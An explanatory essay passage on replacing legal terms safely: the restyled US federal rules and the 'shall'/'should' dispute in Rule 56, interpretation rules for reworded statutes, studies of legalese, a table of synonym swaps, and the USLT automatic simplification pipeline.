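| "Must" | 375 | "A summons shall be served" | "A summons must be served" |
| Present tense | 50 | "There shall be one form of action" | "There is one form of action" |
| No equivalent, because the drafters tightened the sentence | 35 | "shall be brief but shall show" | "must briefly show" |
| A phrase with "may" | 25 | "each district court shall establish regular times" | "A court may establish regular times" |
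| "Should" | 14 | "A judgment shall not contain a recital" | "A judgment should not include recitals" |
| "Will" | 2 | "shall be taken" | "will be taken" |

Shannon (2008), in *Should Summary Judgment be Granted?*, got slightly different figures. A database search found 510 uses, and Shannon estimated that about 340 became "must" and 29 became "may". Exact counts are difficult because the drafters merged and cut so much text.

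By Kimble's count, in a quarter of cases the drafters did not change "shall" to "must". An editor who replaced every "shall" with "must" would therefore have imposed many duties that the drafters did not think the rules contained. In five places, the drafters turned an apparent duty into a permission, including in the provision on regular times for hearing motions.

### Rule 56: "shall", "should" and "shall" again

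Rule 56 lets a judge decide a civil case without a trial if the evidence leaves nothing for a trial to settle. Suppose a shopper who fell in a supermarket sues the store but, after months of exchanging evidence, has nothing to suggest that the store was at fault. The store can then ask for summary judgment, which would end the case.

From 1938, Rule 56 provided that summary judgment "shall be rendered" if there was "no genuine issue as to any material fact" and the party requesting judgment was legally entitled to win. The drafters had to decide whether a judge could refuse the request and hold a trial even when both conditions were met.

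The committee rejected "must" as too rigid because the Supreme Court had written in a 1986 decision that a trial judge could deny summary judgment if a full trial seemed the better course, and leading treatises and many lower courts also recognised some discretion. The committee rejected "may" as too weak because, in another decision that year, the Court had called summary judgment an integral part of the federal rules. "Should" seemed to mean that judges would normally grant the request but could occasionally refuse. In its explanatory note, the committee wrote that courts would "seldom" use the discretion to refuse.

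The committee published the new Civil Rules for comment in February 2005 and allowed ten months for replies. A group of 11 law professors and 10 practising lawyers reviewed the whole set, and 15 other groups or individuals sent written comments. Only Shannon, a law professor, objected to "should" in Rule 56. The new wording took effect on 1 December 2007.

Shannon argued that "shall" in Rule 56 had always meant "must". Under the rule, the winning party was "entitled" to judgment, and a party entitled to something does not depend on the judge's willingness to grant it. The Supreme Court had called "shall" ordinarily "the language of command" in 1947, and in 1986 it wrote that the plain language of Rule 56 "mandates" summary judgment. In its note, the committee cited a 1948 decision to support a judge's discretion to refuse summary judgment, but Shannon read that decision as holding only that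 the Court should not settle a question of great public importance on a thin record.

Shannon also noticed that the drafters had changed "shall" to "must" elsewhere in Rule 56, which made "should" look even weaker. The old rule had used "shall" for both kinds of provision. Because the new rule used "must" for some duties and "should" for granting judgment, a lawyer could invoke the usual presumption that different words have different meanings.

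Meanwhile, the committee had begun a separate project to bring Rule 56 into line with how courts actually handled summary judgment. It decided early on not to change the standard for granting summary judgment. By the time the proposal was ready for publication in 2008, several members of the Standing Committee thought "should" was a mistranslation, so the committee invited comments on the word. Gensler counted 48 written comments on the choice between "must" and "should", and 25 witnesses who discussed it at hearings in Washington, San Antonio and San Francisco.

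Lawyers who usually represent defendants mostly wanted "must", since defendants often use summary judgment to avoid the cost of a trial or a forced settlement. They told the committee that some lawyers were already changing their bargaining positions because they believed judges had gained discretion. One witness reported that a popular handbook on the rules took the same view. Others feared that later judges would read more and more discretion into "should", even if judges in 2008 understood what the committee had meant.

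Lawyers who usually represent claimants generally defended "should" as an accurate account of earlier case law. Cooper (2014), in *Revising Civil Rule 56*, gives some reasons for letting judges refuse summary judgment. When the evidence is close, a short trial can take a judge less time than deciding the motion, and an appeal court may reverse a summary judgment and send the case to trial anyway. The paper record may also be too incomplete to show what live witnesses would establish. But a trial is expensive for the parties, and some defendants, such as officials with legal immunity, have a right to avoid one.

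The evidence that "should" had changed the law was thin. Most of it came from advocates with an interest in the answer, who were predicting what courts would do rather than reporting cases that had already come out differently. Gensler doubted that anyone had established how large the risk was, but thought that even a small risk might be too much for so central a rule.

The committee met immediately after the last hearing, in February 2009, and could not agree on either word. It decided to restore "shall", treating it as a sacred phrase that the committee should never have altered, and confirmed the decision unanimously in April. Since 1 December 2010, Rule 56 has provided that the court "shall grant summary judgment" when a party meets the standard.

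### Why the committee could keep an ambiguous word but not translate it

The committee's official objection to "shall" was that it was inherently ambiguous, which was also the reason to restore it. Courts had disagreed about whether a judge could refuse summary judgment. A court that treated "shall" as mandatory would have to change its practice if the rule said "should", and a court that recognised discretion would have to change if it said "must". Only "shall" let every court carry on as before, so no replacement would have been legally equivalent in every court.

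Cooper explains the decision by two conventions from the restyling projects. Drafters had to carry forward any ambiguity that courts had not resolved, and they could not change sacred phrases. The committee had originally thought the case law was settled enough to justify "should", but a memorandum later showed that many courts recognised discretion while others seemed to deny it. The committee had misjudged how far judges agreed on the law more than the meaning of an English word.

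Another change in the 2010 rule supports this explanation. In 2007 the drafters had kept "genuine issue as to any material fact" as a sacred phrase, but in 2010 the committee replaced "issue" with "dispute" and explained that the standard remained the same. This was fairly safe because "issue" and "dispute", unlike "must" and "should", did not represent opposing views of what a judge had to decide.

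The committee also easily found a clear word when it was willing to change the law. A neighbouring provision governs how judges treat undisputed facts when they do not grant everything a party has asked for. Its wording changed from "shall if practicable" to "should" in 2007 and to "may" in 2010. The committee made the last change to give judges more discretion.

The return of "shall" dismayed Kimble, who called it "an incredible postscript" to the project. He thinks that ambiguity is the worst fault in legal drafting, and that the committee's inability to agree on what "shall" meant was a perfect lesson in why nobody should use it. Gensler takes him to be saying that the committee should have worked harder to find an alternative. The committee had invited comments on sentences that avoided such verbs, but was not sure that any of them would preserve the standard exactly.

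Kimble is right about new texts, because their drafters can decide whether judges have discretion and then choose "must" or "may". The restylers had no authority to decide that question, so they could not choose a clear word. The drawback of their caution is that litigants still cannot tell from the text whether a judge may refuse summary judgment. Cooper thinks courts can often work out such complex choices better over many cases, and reports that some courts have continued to recognise the discretion.

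The restored "shall" may also mislead a reader who does not know this history. The rules otherwise use "must" for duties, so the presumption about changed words suggests that "shall" means something else. Gensler insists that the return to "shall" merely restored the law as it stood on 30 November 2007, neither giving judges discretion nor taking it away. Readers have to consult the older cases to learn what the law was then.

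### The Evidence Rules committee's test

The committee that restyled the Evidence Rules published its test for a change of substance in its 2011 note to Rule 101. It treated an edit as substantive, and rejected it, if any of these conditions applied:

- Under the existing practice in any circuit (one of the regions or divisions of the federal appeal courts), the edit could lead to a different result on whether a court admits a piece of evidence.
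- Under the existing practice in any circuit, it could change the procedure for making that decision, such as the time by which a lawyer has to object.
- It would restructure a rule in a way that altered how courts and lawyers think and argue about admissibility.
- It would change a sacred phrase, meaning one so familiar in practice that altering it would be unduly disruptive.

The note gives "unfair prejudice" and "truth of the matter asserted" as examples of sacred phrases. A judge may exclude evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as proof. Nearly all evidence against a defendant is prejudicial in the everyday sense that it hurts the defence. Prejudice is "unfair" only if the evidence tempts jurors to decide on an improper basis, such as disgust at a gruesome photograph. An editor who replaced the phrase with "unfair harm" might therefore invite arguments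 about other kinds of harm. "Truth of the matter asserted" is part of the definition of hearsay, which is roughly an out-of-court statement used to prove that the statement is true.

The phrase "in any circuit" makes the test strict, because an edit that matches the majority view still fails if it would change results in a single circuit that takes a different view. The civil committee's choice of "should" would probably have failed, since the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, had stated in 1994 that a judge must grant summary judgment when the other side lacks sufficient evidence.

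This test is easier to apply than the full standard of legal equivalence because a researcher can look up existing practice. But it can miss a difference that would appear only on facts no court has considered yet. The committee's test is also stricter in one way, because it protects familiar phrases even when a replacement would have the same legal effect. The drafters accepted some loss of readability to keep the wording familiar to people who already knew the rules.

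### The case against restyling

Edward Hartnett, a law professor, opposed the new Civil Rules in *Against (Mere) Restyling* (2006), arguing that the committee had left some possible changes in meaning unresolved. Shannon later quoted this warning in the dispute over "should" but thought the changes were positive on balance.

One of Shannon's objections also applies to the committee's method. The Civil Rules have essentially the same binding force as federal statutes and a formal amendment process. If courts depart from the text and restylers then rewrite it to match, the courts have in effect amended the rule. Whether such a rewrite counts as a change depends on whether one thinks the law was the old text or the courts' settled practice. The committee aimed to preserve practice, so it could promise "no change" and still turn an apparent duty into a permission.

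A FindLaw columnist broadened the critics' argument, saying that it may be impossible to rewrite law without changing its meaning, and that if it is possible, it has no clear point. The second claim is weak, because a rewritten text can have the same legal effect and be easier to read. Kimble reports that a class of law students rated the clarity of the old Civil Rules at 4.8 out of 10 and the new ones at 8.4. The class was at the school where he taught, so the figures are only suggestive, but it is believable that the students found the new rules clearer.

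Critics also worried that re-adopting the rules could override existing statutes, even where the substance of the rules had not changed. Under federal law, a new rule of procedure displaces conflicting statutes already in force. The *Supersession Memorandum* (2006) therefore proposed Rule 86(b) to stop the restyled rules from gaining priority merely because they had a new date. Rule 86(b) now provides that the 2007 amendments do not affect which of two conflicting laws counts as the later one.

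Cooper conceded much of the critics' case. He expected lawyers to search the new wording for advantage, at first knowing that the committee had intended no change, and later without remembering the old text at all. He accepted that some meanings would change, but argued that they would change without a restyling too, as judges met new circumstances and improved on the original drafters' ideas. He thought a project that froze the present meaning of every rule would be "a disaster".

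This is a reasonable defence of the project, but not of the slogan "clarity without change" in Cooper's title. It treats restyling as a question of costs and benefits. Cooper admitted that even a decade or two of experience might yield only impressions and anecdotes about whether the benefits outweigh the costs. He also considered restyling a few rules at a time, with full study of their substance. The committee rejected this because it would take so many years that members would tire or leave, and because mixing style and substance would encourage lawyers to find a new meaning in every comma.

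Kimble's main reply is that only a small number of the hundreds of rules and thousands of provisions have needed adjustment since, and that the committees can repair mistakes. That record is good evidence against the fear of widespread disruption. It is weaker evidence that the meaning survived everywhere, because a change that nobody noticed, or that judges accepted, would not have led to a repair. Only Shannon objected to "should" in 2005, and organised objections came only after defence lawyers realised what was at stake.

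### Legal rules for reworded texts

Legislatures and courts have also made rules for reading rewritten legal texts. These rules differ in how much they protect a drafter who chooses a poor synonym. Suppose a legislature modernises its road accident scheme and replaces "automobile" with "vehicle", intending no change. A cyclist then injures a pedestrian, who claims compensation, arguing that a bicycle is a vehicle.

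In Australia, section 15AC of the *Acts Interpretation Act 1901* applies when one federal Act has expressed an idea in particular words and a later Act "appears to have expressed the same idea" in different words for the sake of a clearer style. Judges must not treat the ideas as different merely because the wording differs. The *Income Tax Assessment Act 1997*, which rewrote parts of an older tax statute, contains its own version of this rule.

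Section 15AC would help against an argument that rested only on the change of wording, such as a claim that "begin" must mean something other than "commence". It helps less with "vehicle", because the pedestrian can argue that the new word expresses a broader idea, and the section gives no test for whether two ideas are the same. The drafter should therefore record the purpose, for example in an official note stating that "vehicle" replaces "automobile" and covers the same machines, though defining "vehicle" would be safer.

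American federal courts apply a stronger presumption when Congress reorganises and rewords existing law. In *Fourco Glass Co. v. Transmirra Products Corp.* (1957), a patent owner sued a West Virginia company in New York. The old statute had allowed patent suits in the district of which the defendant was "an inhabitant". In a general revision of 1948, Congress changed this to the district where the defendant "resides". Another section of the revised code defined a corporation's "residence" much more broadly, to include any district where it did business.

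The patent owner argued that the wider definition now applied to patent suits. The Supreme Court disagreed. The officials who prepared the revision had treated "inhabitant" and "resident" as synonyms in this context, and the Court held that judges should not presume a change of law from a change of language in such a revision "unless an intent to make such changes is clearly expressed". "Resides" therefore kept the narrow meaning of the word it replaced. For a corporation, this meant its state of incorporation.

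Under this presumption, the pedestrian would probably lose. Because the drafter did not mean to change the law, the judge would read "vehicle" as "automobile", despite its broader ordinary meaning, unless the legislature had clearly meant to include bicycles. But the presumption applies only if the court sees the new text as a tidying exercise. When Congress amends a statute in the ordinary way, courts usually presume the opposite, that new words are meant to have a real effect.

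The presumption also did not prevent a long dispute over "resides", which arose because the new word matched a term that the code defined elsewhere. After Congress amended that general definition in 1988, the appeals court for patent cases decided that the wider meaning now applied, and for nearly three decades patent owners could sue companies in many more places. The Supreme Court returned to the narrow meaning in *TC Heartland v. Kraft Foods* (2017).

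Texas gives less protection. In *Fleming Foods of Texas v. Rylander* (1999), a grocery wholesaler sought a refund of sales tax it had paid to its suppliers, who passed the tax on to the state. Under the older law, only someone who had paid the state directly could claim. When the legislature reorganised its tax statutes, the new section allowed a claim by "the person who paid the tax", and the legislature declared that it intended no substantive change. The Texas Supreme Court nevertheless allowed the wholesaler to claim. It held that when the words of a supposedly nonsubstantive code are direct and unambiguous and cannot be reconciled with the old law, the new words prevail.

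The pedestrian would have her best chance under this approach. If the judge thought "vehicle" unambiguously included bicycles, the legislature's statement that it intended no change would not preserve the old limit. A drafter working under the Texas rule has to check the new text as if the old one had never existed, and should not leave out a qualification just because everyone in the office knows it applies.

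There is a good argument for the Texas rule, even though it can give effect to a mistake. A rewritten statute is supposed to be easier to use, and it is not much easier if readers have to consult the repealed version to understand the new words. The Australian and federal rules protect people who relied on the old law but disadvantage those who read only the new one. Texas leaves the legislature to correct a bad rewrite, as it did here. The section now allows a claim only by the person who "directly paid the tax to this state".

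## How many legal words can be replaced safely

When the federal committees restyled their rules, they changed thousands of words and had to put very few back. Advocates of plain legal language see this as typical. They argue that most legal jargon is not a term of art, that readers understand plain wording better, and that lawyers do not find plain wording any less binding. They accept that a few words are hard to replace, so the return of "shall" to Rule 56 does not refute them. The dispute is over how many such words there are and whether an editor can identify them.

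### Words that courts have interpreted

Lawyers often defend traditional wording by saying that courts have already settled what it means. In *Legalese and the Myth of Case Precedent*, Barr, Hathaway and colleagues (1985) checked how much of one document's wording this defence could cover.

One study took a standard Michigan form for selling real estate, circled the words and phrases that seemed likely to have a history in court, and searched for them in Michigan Supreme Court decisions from 1937 to April 1985. A case counted only if the expression seemed to be in dispute or important to the result.

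| Result | Words or phrases | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| A court had discussed it as a significant issue | 15 | "marketable title", "liquidated damages", "option" |
| It appeared in a case that might be a precedent | 24 | "earnest money", "covenant", "null and void" |
| They did not search for it, but it might have precedent or no substitute | 11 | "mortgage", "escrow", "title" |
| Total | 50 | |

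The form has about 1,820 words, so they estimated that about 3 per cent of its words had possible precedent. They admitted that the project was too short to be conclusive.

The study by Barr and colleagues is small, covers one type of document in one state, and probably undercounts. They searched only decisions of the state's highest court, and only for expressions they had picked out by eye. They counted each expression once but compared the total with every word on the page, including repeats. "Title" appears more than a dozen times, so these expressions make up more than 3 per cent of the text.

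In another respect, the figure is too high, because a word can be litigated without being a term of art. The 50 include "retain" and "benefit". Kimble (2013), in *You Think the Law Requires Legalese?*, notes that litigants have often fought over "herein", which is hardly a term of art.

Nobody seems to have done a larger count since. Kimble relied on the 1985 figure in 2013, as did *Readable Contracts, part 2*, a 2022 University of Texas blog post on legal writing. Both made the finding sound firmer than it was. Kimble wrote that less than 3 per cent of the words had "significant legal meaning based on precedent", but in the original count only 15 expressions, under 1 per cent, had clearly been significant issues in a case.

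In the closest later work, the Centre for Plain Legal Language at Sydney University published essays in 1995 on whether 30 expressions that many lawyers would call terms of art could be replaced. Kimble reports that the researchers found almost every one to be unnecessary, troublesome, replaceable with a plain equivalent, or best used with a plainer term. This is encouraging, but an expression best used with a plainer term is not necessarily replaceable, and Kimble does not say how many expressions fell into each group.

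Kimble (2024), in *Flimsy claims for legalese and false criticisms of plain language*, adds that lawyers overestimate how settled terms of art are. He asks why so many cases have tried to interpret a term if it is so precise. Barr and colleagues similarly argued that some expressions have too much precedent, because courts have read the same words in conflicting ways. This is a good reason not to use such a term in a new contract, but replacing it in an old one raises the same problem as replacing "shall".

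The 15 expressions on the Michigan list that courts had discussed as significant issues include "marketable title" and ordinary-looking words such as "offer", "agree", "deliver" and "occupy".

### What makes legal texts hard to read

The evidence that plain wording helps readers is much better. In 2022, Martínez and two cognitive scientists, Francis Mollica and Edward Gibson, published *Poor Writing, Not Specialized Concepts, Drives Processing Difficulty in Legal Language*. They analysed about 10 million words and compared contracts with nine other kinds of written and spoken English, according to the abstract quoted in Adams Drafting's *A Comparative Corpus Analysis Tells Us Nothing We Don’t Already Know*. The contracts made up about 3.5 million words, according to MIT News' *Objection*.

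The contracts contained far more rare jargon, passive verbs, unusual capitals and centre-embedded clauses, which interrupt the middle of a sentence. They also had more words with a more common synonym than any other genre the researchers studied, including academic writing. A summary on the legal site JD Supra explains that specialised concepts are not the only reason legal language is hard, because many of its rare words have familiar counterparts, such as "after the fact" for "ex post facto". Physicists, by contrast, have no everyday word for "quark", so anyone who wants to understand physics has to learn it.

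A more common synonym may not be legally equivalent. "Compensate" is more common than "indemnify", but replacing one with the other can change who pays for an accident. The comparison shows how many words an editor might consider replacing, but fewer are safe to replace.

The researchers then tested 184 people in two experiments, using contract excerpts with and without these features. Readers without legal training typically recalled about 38 per cent of the traditional version and between 45 and 50 per cent of the plain one, according to MIT News' *Even lawyers don’t like legalese*. Embedded clauses reduced recall the most. Replacing rare words such as "lessee" with common ones such as "tenant" also helped, while passive verbs and unusual capitals did not make the texts harder to understand.

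So an editor who wants to help readers should start with the sentences, which often need no new vocabulary. Gibson says that writers could remove embedded clauses "and not affect the meaning in any way". This is nearly right, but the researchers' own example may change the meaning slightly. The original sentence cuts severance pay if any company payment would be subject to a certain tax, and it defines "all such payments and benefits" as the "Total Payments" partway through. Their rewrite gives the definition its own sentence but drops "such", which weakens a lawyer's argument that the Total Payments are only the payments that would be subject to the tax. The University of Texas version makes the same split and keeps "such".

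Earlier experiments mostly found that plain language helps readers. Kimble collected several of them in the mid-1990s in *Answering the Critics of Plain Language*. In one, plain versions of spoken jury instructions raised comprehension from 45 to 59 per cent. In another, readers of a medical consent form answered 2.36 out of 5 questions correctly on average, and readers of a revised form answered 4.52. Lawyers and law students took a third to a half as long to understand plain versions of some Australian legislation as the originals.

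One result went the other way at first. Researchers rewrote four legal documents, and readers' errors fell by about half on three of them but rose on the fourth, an insurance policy. Errors on the policy fell only after the researchers had revised it again and added examples. Kimble's collection later grew to 50 studies, 18 of them on legal documents, according to the Center for Plain Language's *Ever get lost in an official or legal document?*

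These experiments measure how well people understand the text they are given. If an editor has replaced "consideration" with "payment", readers may remember the new clause perfectly and still be wrong about their rights.

### Whether lawyers find plain wording less binding

In a 2023 study, Martínez, Mollica and Gibson gave the same recall and comprehension tests to American lawyers. In the first experiment, 105 lawyers read contract excerpts, some in legalese and some in plain English. They recalled about 45 per cent of the legalese and just over 50 per cent of the plain text. Lawyers recalled about as much of the legalese as lay readers did of the plain version.

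Cosmos' *Even lawyers hate reading "legalese"* reports that the researchers recruited 102 other lawyers for the second experiment. The experiment used twelve pairs of excerpts, according to Big Think, and the lawyers rated each excerpt they saw on its quality, its enforceability, whether they would sign it and whether a client would agree to it. They preferred the plain versions on quality and on how likely a client would be to sign, and they rated the two versions equally enforceable.

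This is useful evidence against the belief that plain contracts look amateurish to other lawyers. Half of the participants in one experiment had attended a top-25 law school or worked at a top-200 firm, according to Transblawg's *Even lawyers do not like legalese* (2023). Transblawg also notes that no participant saw both versions of a pair. This is a sensible way to stop people guessing what the researchers hoped to find, but it also means that nobody was comparing the versions for differences in meaning.

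Of five explanations for why lawyers write legalese despite disliking it, the 2023 results supported only one, that they copy old contracts. *Even Laypeople Use Legalese* (Martinez, Mollica and Gibson, 2024) suggests that copying is not the whole explanation. In one experiment, 200 people wrote either a law against a crime or a story about someone committing it. About 48 per cent of the sentences in the laws had embedded clauses, compared with 6 per cent in the stories. People who revised a draft did not write more convolutedly than people who started from scratch. In a second experiment, 80 people wrote either a law or a tour guide's description of one, and 55 per cent of the sentences in the laws had embedded clauses, compared with 26 per cent in the descriptions.

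The researchers think that people use odd sentences to give a law a ritual authority, like that of a magic spell. Ken Adams, who wrote a widely used manual on contract drafting, replies in *Another Misleading Attempt to Explain Why Legalese Is the Way It Is* on Adams Drafting that they may simply be imitating the bloated legal prose they have seen all their lives. Adams's explanation seems more likely, but either one supports the case for plain language, because untrained people who write this way are not doing it to preserve precise legal distinctions.

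### Enforceability and equivalence

Adams dislikes legalese, but in Adams Drafting's *Lawyer Attitudes to Contracts Legalese* he argues that it was pointless for the 2023 study to ask lawyers about enforceability. He compares the question to asking people whether the earth is flat. If the original clause raises no enforceability problem and the plain version has the same meaning, he reasons, the plain version raises none either.

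Adams also thinks the excerpts made the choice too easy. The one published "legalese" excerpt contains "inter se", "scienter" and "hereinbefore". He searched the contracts that companies had filed with the SEC over 60 days and found "scienter" in 13, "inter se" in 21 and "hereunder" in more than 9,000. The "simple" version kept "willfully", a word he would avoid. Lawyers may have been choosing a fairly ordinary text over an unusually bad one.

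Adams's most important objection is that the excerpts, judging from the published pair, seem to avoid phrases that cause real disputes, such as "indemnify and hold harmless", "consequential damages" and promises to use certain "efforts". He concedes that the researchers could hardly have included these, because the two versions would then arguably have had different meanings. But that means the study assumed that the two versions were equivalent, which is what an editor needs to establish.

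Replacing a word can leave a clause enforceable but change its meaning. The dairy's repair clause was just as enforceable with "machinery" as with "Equipment", but the owner might no longer have had to repair the crates. Even a rating of equivalence would have been a prediction, made with no facts in dispute and no opposing lawyer. The 2007 version of Rule 56 got through a review by 21 professors and lawyers, and only Shannon objected to "should".

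Adams sent Martínez a draft of his critique. Martínez replied that much of it looked "pretty reasonable" and that he had some comments, but after consulting his co-authors he decided not to send any. Adams was still complaining about this in 2024.

Other lawyers worry that new wording would lose the benefit of past court decisions. Jeremy Telman, a law professor, says in Scientific American's *Even Lawyers Don’t Understand Legalese, New Study Shows* that a drafter who changes tested wording is "rolling the dice" on how a court will read it. *For Whom Should Lawyers Write?* (2022), on the legal blog Simple Justice, argues that nobody wants to lose a case over plain words when well-defined ones were available.

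Martínez replied that if the old language were truly bulletproof, perhaps nobody would have challenged it in court. This is only a partial answer, because the first people to litigate a phrase pay to settle its meaning, and everyone who copies it afterwards can rely on the ruling. His reply is stronger for phrases that courts keep having to interpret, and for the large majority of words, which have no ruling behind them.

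A stronger reply from defenders of plain language is that the precision of the old texts is often imaginary. Kimble gives an example in *The Great Myth That Plain Language is not Precise*. A critic found three possible errors in a lawyer's published plain rewrite of an indemnification clause. One was that the rewrite said a party "may select counsel satisfactory to the other party", which does not quite require the other side's approval. But the original was hardly clearer, since it said only that a party was "entitled" to take over the defence with satisfactory counsel.

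The Law Reform Commission of Victoria, which rewrote some of that Australian state's legislation, argued that mistakes in a plain version come from the difficulty of understanding the original, and that a drafter can correct them without going back to the old style. This is a fair defence of plain English as a way of writing new texts. But an editor of an existing text has to translate it, so mistakes of translation are the ones that matter for that work.

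### A few words carry much of the risk

The words that people take to court tend to be the ones that decide who gets the money. So even if the Michigan count is roughly right, it doesn't follow that simplifying a contract is about 97 per cent safe.

Under the Michigan form, a seller whose buyer backs out may keep the deposit "as liquidated damages", a sum the parties fix in advance as compensation for a breach. Courts generally enforce such a clause if the sum is reasonable, but refuse to enforce a "penalty", a sum meant to punish. Most people would call losing a deposit a penalty. An editor who replaced "liquidated damages" with "a penalty" would change two words out of 1,820 and give the buyer an argument for getting the deposit back.

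Small risks also add up. Suppose an editor replaces all 50 expressions on the Michigan list, and each replacement independently has a 2 per cent chance of changing the legal effect. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 per cent. The 2 per cent is made up, but the calculation shows why an editor who is right about nearly every word can still change the document's legal effect.

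However, most changes of meaning do no harm, because most contracts never reach a judge. The University of Texas post cites estimates that up to 9 per cent of contracts lead to a dispute and fewer than 0.1 per cent to litigation. It also argues that rewriting the contracts Martínez and colleagues studied would probably not be worth the cost, since they seem to be commercial agreements between companies with lawyers. Simplifying is much easier to justify for a tenant's lease or a car insurance policy, whose readers usually have no lawyer to explain it.

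### Eleven replacements

Jeffrey Ammon, a commercial lawyer in Michigan, tells clients that indemnification is "legalese for payment". In *Indemnification* (2013), he advises drafters to abandon the word and rewrite the clause from scratch. Only replacing "indemnify" with "compensate" is riskier, because "compensate" suggests making good a loss that one has caused, while a duty to indemnify can be much wider.

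Two Michigan cases show how wide an indemnity can be. In one, a motorcyclist was badly hurt at a roadworks site, and the general contractor sought indemnity from the asphalt subcontractor. The appeal court held that the subcontractor had to pay whether or not it had been negligent, as the National Law Review reports. In the other, described in PHCPPros' *The sub built a roof for a pool*, an appeal court had refused a contractor indemnity because no outsider had made a claim against it. The Michigan Supreme Court found this reading too narrow for a clause that covered "all" and "any" losses. California's Civil Code also requires someone who has promised an indemnity to defend the other party against lawsuits on request, unless the contract shows a different intention.

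Many contracts waive "consequential damages," but Ammon (2017) warns in *Waivers of Consequential Damages* that the term does not mean what most clients think, and that clients disagree among themselves about its meaning. An editor who replaces the term with the client's understanding of it will probably change which damages the client has waived.

"Witnesseth" is an archaic word that appears near the start of many contracts. A legal-writing post from the University of Texas (2022) found it 21 times in a collection of contracts and concluded that keeping or removing such words is probably harmless.

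In the table, a replacement is "safe" if it seems unlikely to change the result under any plausible facts, in the kind of text the last column describes.

| Original | Replacement | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| "witnesseth" | Delete it | Safe | It is a flourish that creates no right or duty, as the University of Texas post notes. |
| "give, devise and bequeath" | "give" | Safe | The Sydney researchers recommended "give" alone, as Kimble reports. |
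| "Acts of Congress" | "federal statutes" | Safe | Kimble made this change in the Civil Rules, and an influential colleague who noticed it let it pass. |
| "lessee" | "tenant" | Safe in a lease of land or buildings | It helped readers in the study that MIT News describes. A dairy that hires a bottling machine is a lessee but not a tenant. |
| "terminate" | "end" | Depends on jurisdiction | Under the Uniform Commercial Code, which most American states apply to sales of goods, "termination" excludes ending a contract because of a breach. "End" does not. |
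| "jointly and severally" | "together and individually" | Depends on jurisdiction | The Sydney researchers accepted it for Australia. Kimble expects American research to agree, but a debtor could argue that "individually" means only her own share. |
| "best efforts" | "reasonable efforts" | Depends on jurisdiction | In *Rhodia v Huntsman* (2007), the English High Court treated "best endeavours" as more demanding than "reasonable endeavours". In *Williams v. Energy Transfer* (2017), the Delaware Supreme Court drew no such line between two efforts clauses. |
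| "indemnify" | "compensate" | Unsafe | The duty may not depend on fault, as in the case that the National Law Review reports. |
| "consequential damages" | "indirect losses" | Unsafe | Clients already disagree about what the original covers, according to Ammon, and "indirect" gives them another word to argue over. |
| "liquidated damages" | "penalty" | Unsafe | Courts may refuse to enforce a penalty. Barr and colleagues found Michigan decisions on both words. |
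| "ex post facto law" | "after-the-fact law" | Unsafe | In *Calder v. Bull* (1798), the US Supreme Court limited the constitutional ban on such laws to criminal ones. A backdated tax on income is a law after the fact, but the ban does not cover it. |

The last row uses the pair that illustrated the researchers' argument about synonyms. "After the fact" can safely replace "ex post facto" in a sentence about a committee approving its expenses late, but not when "law" follows. A list of approved synonyms therefore has to include the phrase in which the word appears and the kind of text, as well as the word itself.

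For the unsafe pairs, Kimble suggests keeping the legal term and explaining it where it first appears, as in "attached items (called 'fixtures')". He cites a survey in which members of the public overwhelmingly preferred legal terms with an explanation. He then advises using the plain term from that point on, but this advice needs more caution. A fixture is, roughly, an object so fixed to land or a building that the law treats it as part of the property, and a picture screwed to a wall may be an attached item without being a fixture. If a house sale contract says "attached items" in every later clause, the seller and buyer could argue over the pictures. Explaining "fixtures" once and using it throughout avoids that argument, and the reader has to learn only one new word.

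## How automatic simplification chooses replacement words

Whether each of those eleven replacements was safe depended on the surrounding phrase, the kind of document or the jurisdiction. Text simplification software, which rewrites a text to make it easier to read while keeping its meaning, has often had none of this information. Replacing difficult words with easier ones is called lexical simplification. Before large language models, programs usually did this in a fixed series of steps, called a pipeline, and chose each replacement using statistics about words.

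### The steps of a pipeline

*Unsupervised Simplification of Legal Texts* (Cemri, Çukur and Koç, 2022) describes USLT, a pipeline for simplifying legal English developed at Bilkent University. USLT is now outdated. *Redefining Simplicity* (2025) reports that large language models outperform earlier methods at every level of simplification, from single words to whole documents. But USLT is still worth studying because its steps are explicit, so we can see exactly where legal information is lost.

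USLT begins by looking for difficult words. It compares how often a word appears in a collection of English subtitles, which stands in for everyday speech, and in 27,000 US Supreme Court cases. It expresses each frequency as a Zipf value:

*Z* = log₁₀((*F* + 1) / (*W* + *N*)) + 3

Here *F* is the number of times the word appears, *W* is the length of the collection in millions of words, and *N* is the number of different words in it, also in millions. A word that appears about once per million words scores 3, and each additional point means the word is ten times as common. USLT flags a word if it is very rare in the subtitles or if its subtitle score is far below its court score. It also flags a list of 400 legal expressions, such as "actus reus".

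USLT gets candidate replacements for each flagged word from Legal-BERT, a masked language model, meaning one trained to fill in blanks in sentences. Legal-BERT was trained on legal documents. USLT blanks out all the flagged words, gives the model both the blanked sentence and the original, and takes the 76 most probable words for each blank. It discards candidates that are on the list of difficult words, are not real English words, or are a different part of speech from the original word.

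It then gives each remaining candidate a score and uses the one with the highest:

score = 3.00*B* + 1.42*C* + 0.36*M* + 2.00*F* + 4.61*L*

- *B* is the probability that the language model gives the candidate.
- *C* is the similarity between the candidate and the original word, calculated from the words that tend to appear near each of them.
- *M* is higher when the model can easily predict the two words on either side of the candidate.
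- *F* is the candidate's Zipf value in the subtitles.
- *L* is the number of letters raised to the power −3.78, which favours short words.

Finally, USLT splits long sentences into shorter ones.

Cemri and colleagues chose the weights by computer search, looking for values that did well on two readability formulas and a measure of similarity to the original. Word length has the largest weight but almost no influence, because *L* is tiny for any ordinary word. A three-letter word gains only 0.07 points from its length. Frequency contributes between 2 and 14 points, while *B* can add at most 3 and *C* at most 1.42.

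The researchers' tests confirm that frequency has the most influence in the formula. When they removed it, the output became harder to read, rising from a school grade level of 10.95 to 11.83, but also closer in meaning to the original. Removing any other feature changed the grade level by less than 0.1. So USLT mostly chooses the most common word that fits the blank.

### One clause, step by step

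Suppose a family's insurance policy contains this exclusion: "We do not pay for injury sustained while occupying any automobile that a relative owns." The policy's definitions page defines "automobile" as a car, van or pickup truck. The example below is worked by hand with made-up frequencies and probabilities, and is not output from USLT.

Suppose "automobile" scores 2.9 in the subtitles and 4.6 in the court cases, and USLT flags any word with a gap of more than 1.6. The gap is 1.7, so USLT flags "automobile". It works on one sentence at a time, so it doesn't use the definition of "automobile" on the definitions page. An editor who had read that page would leave the word alone.

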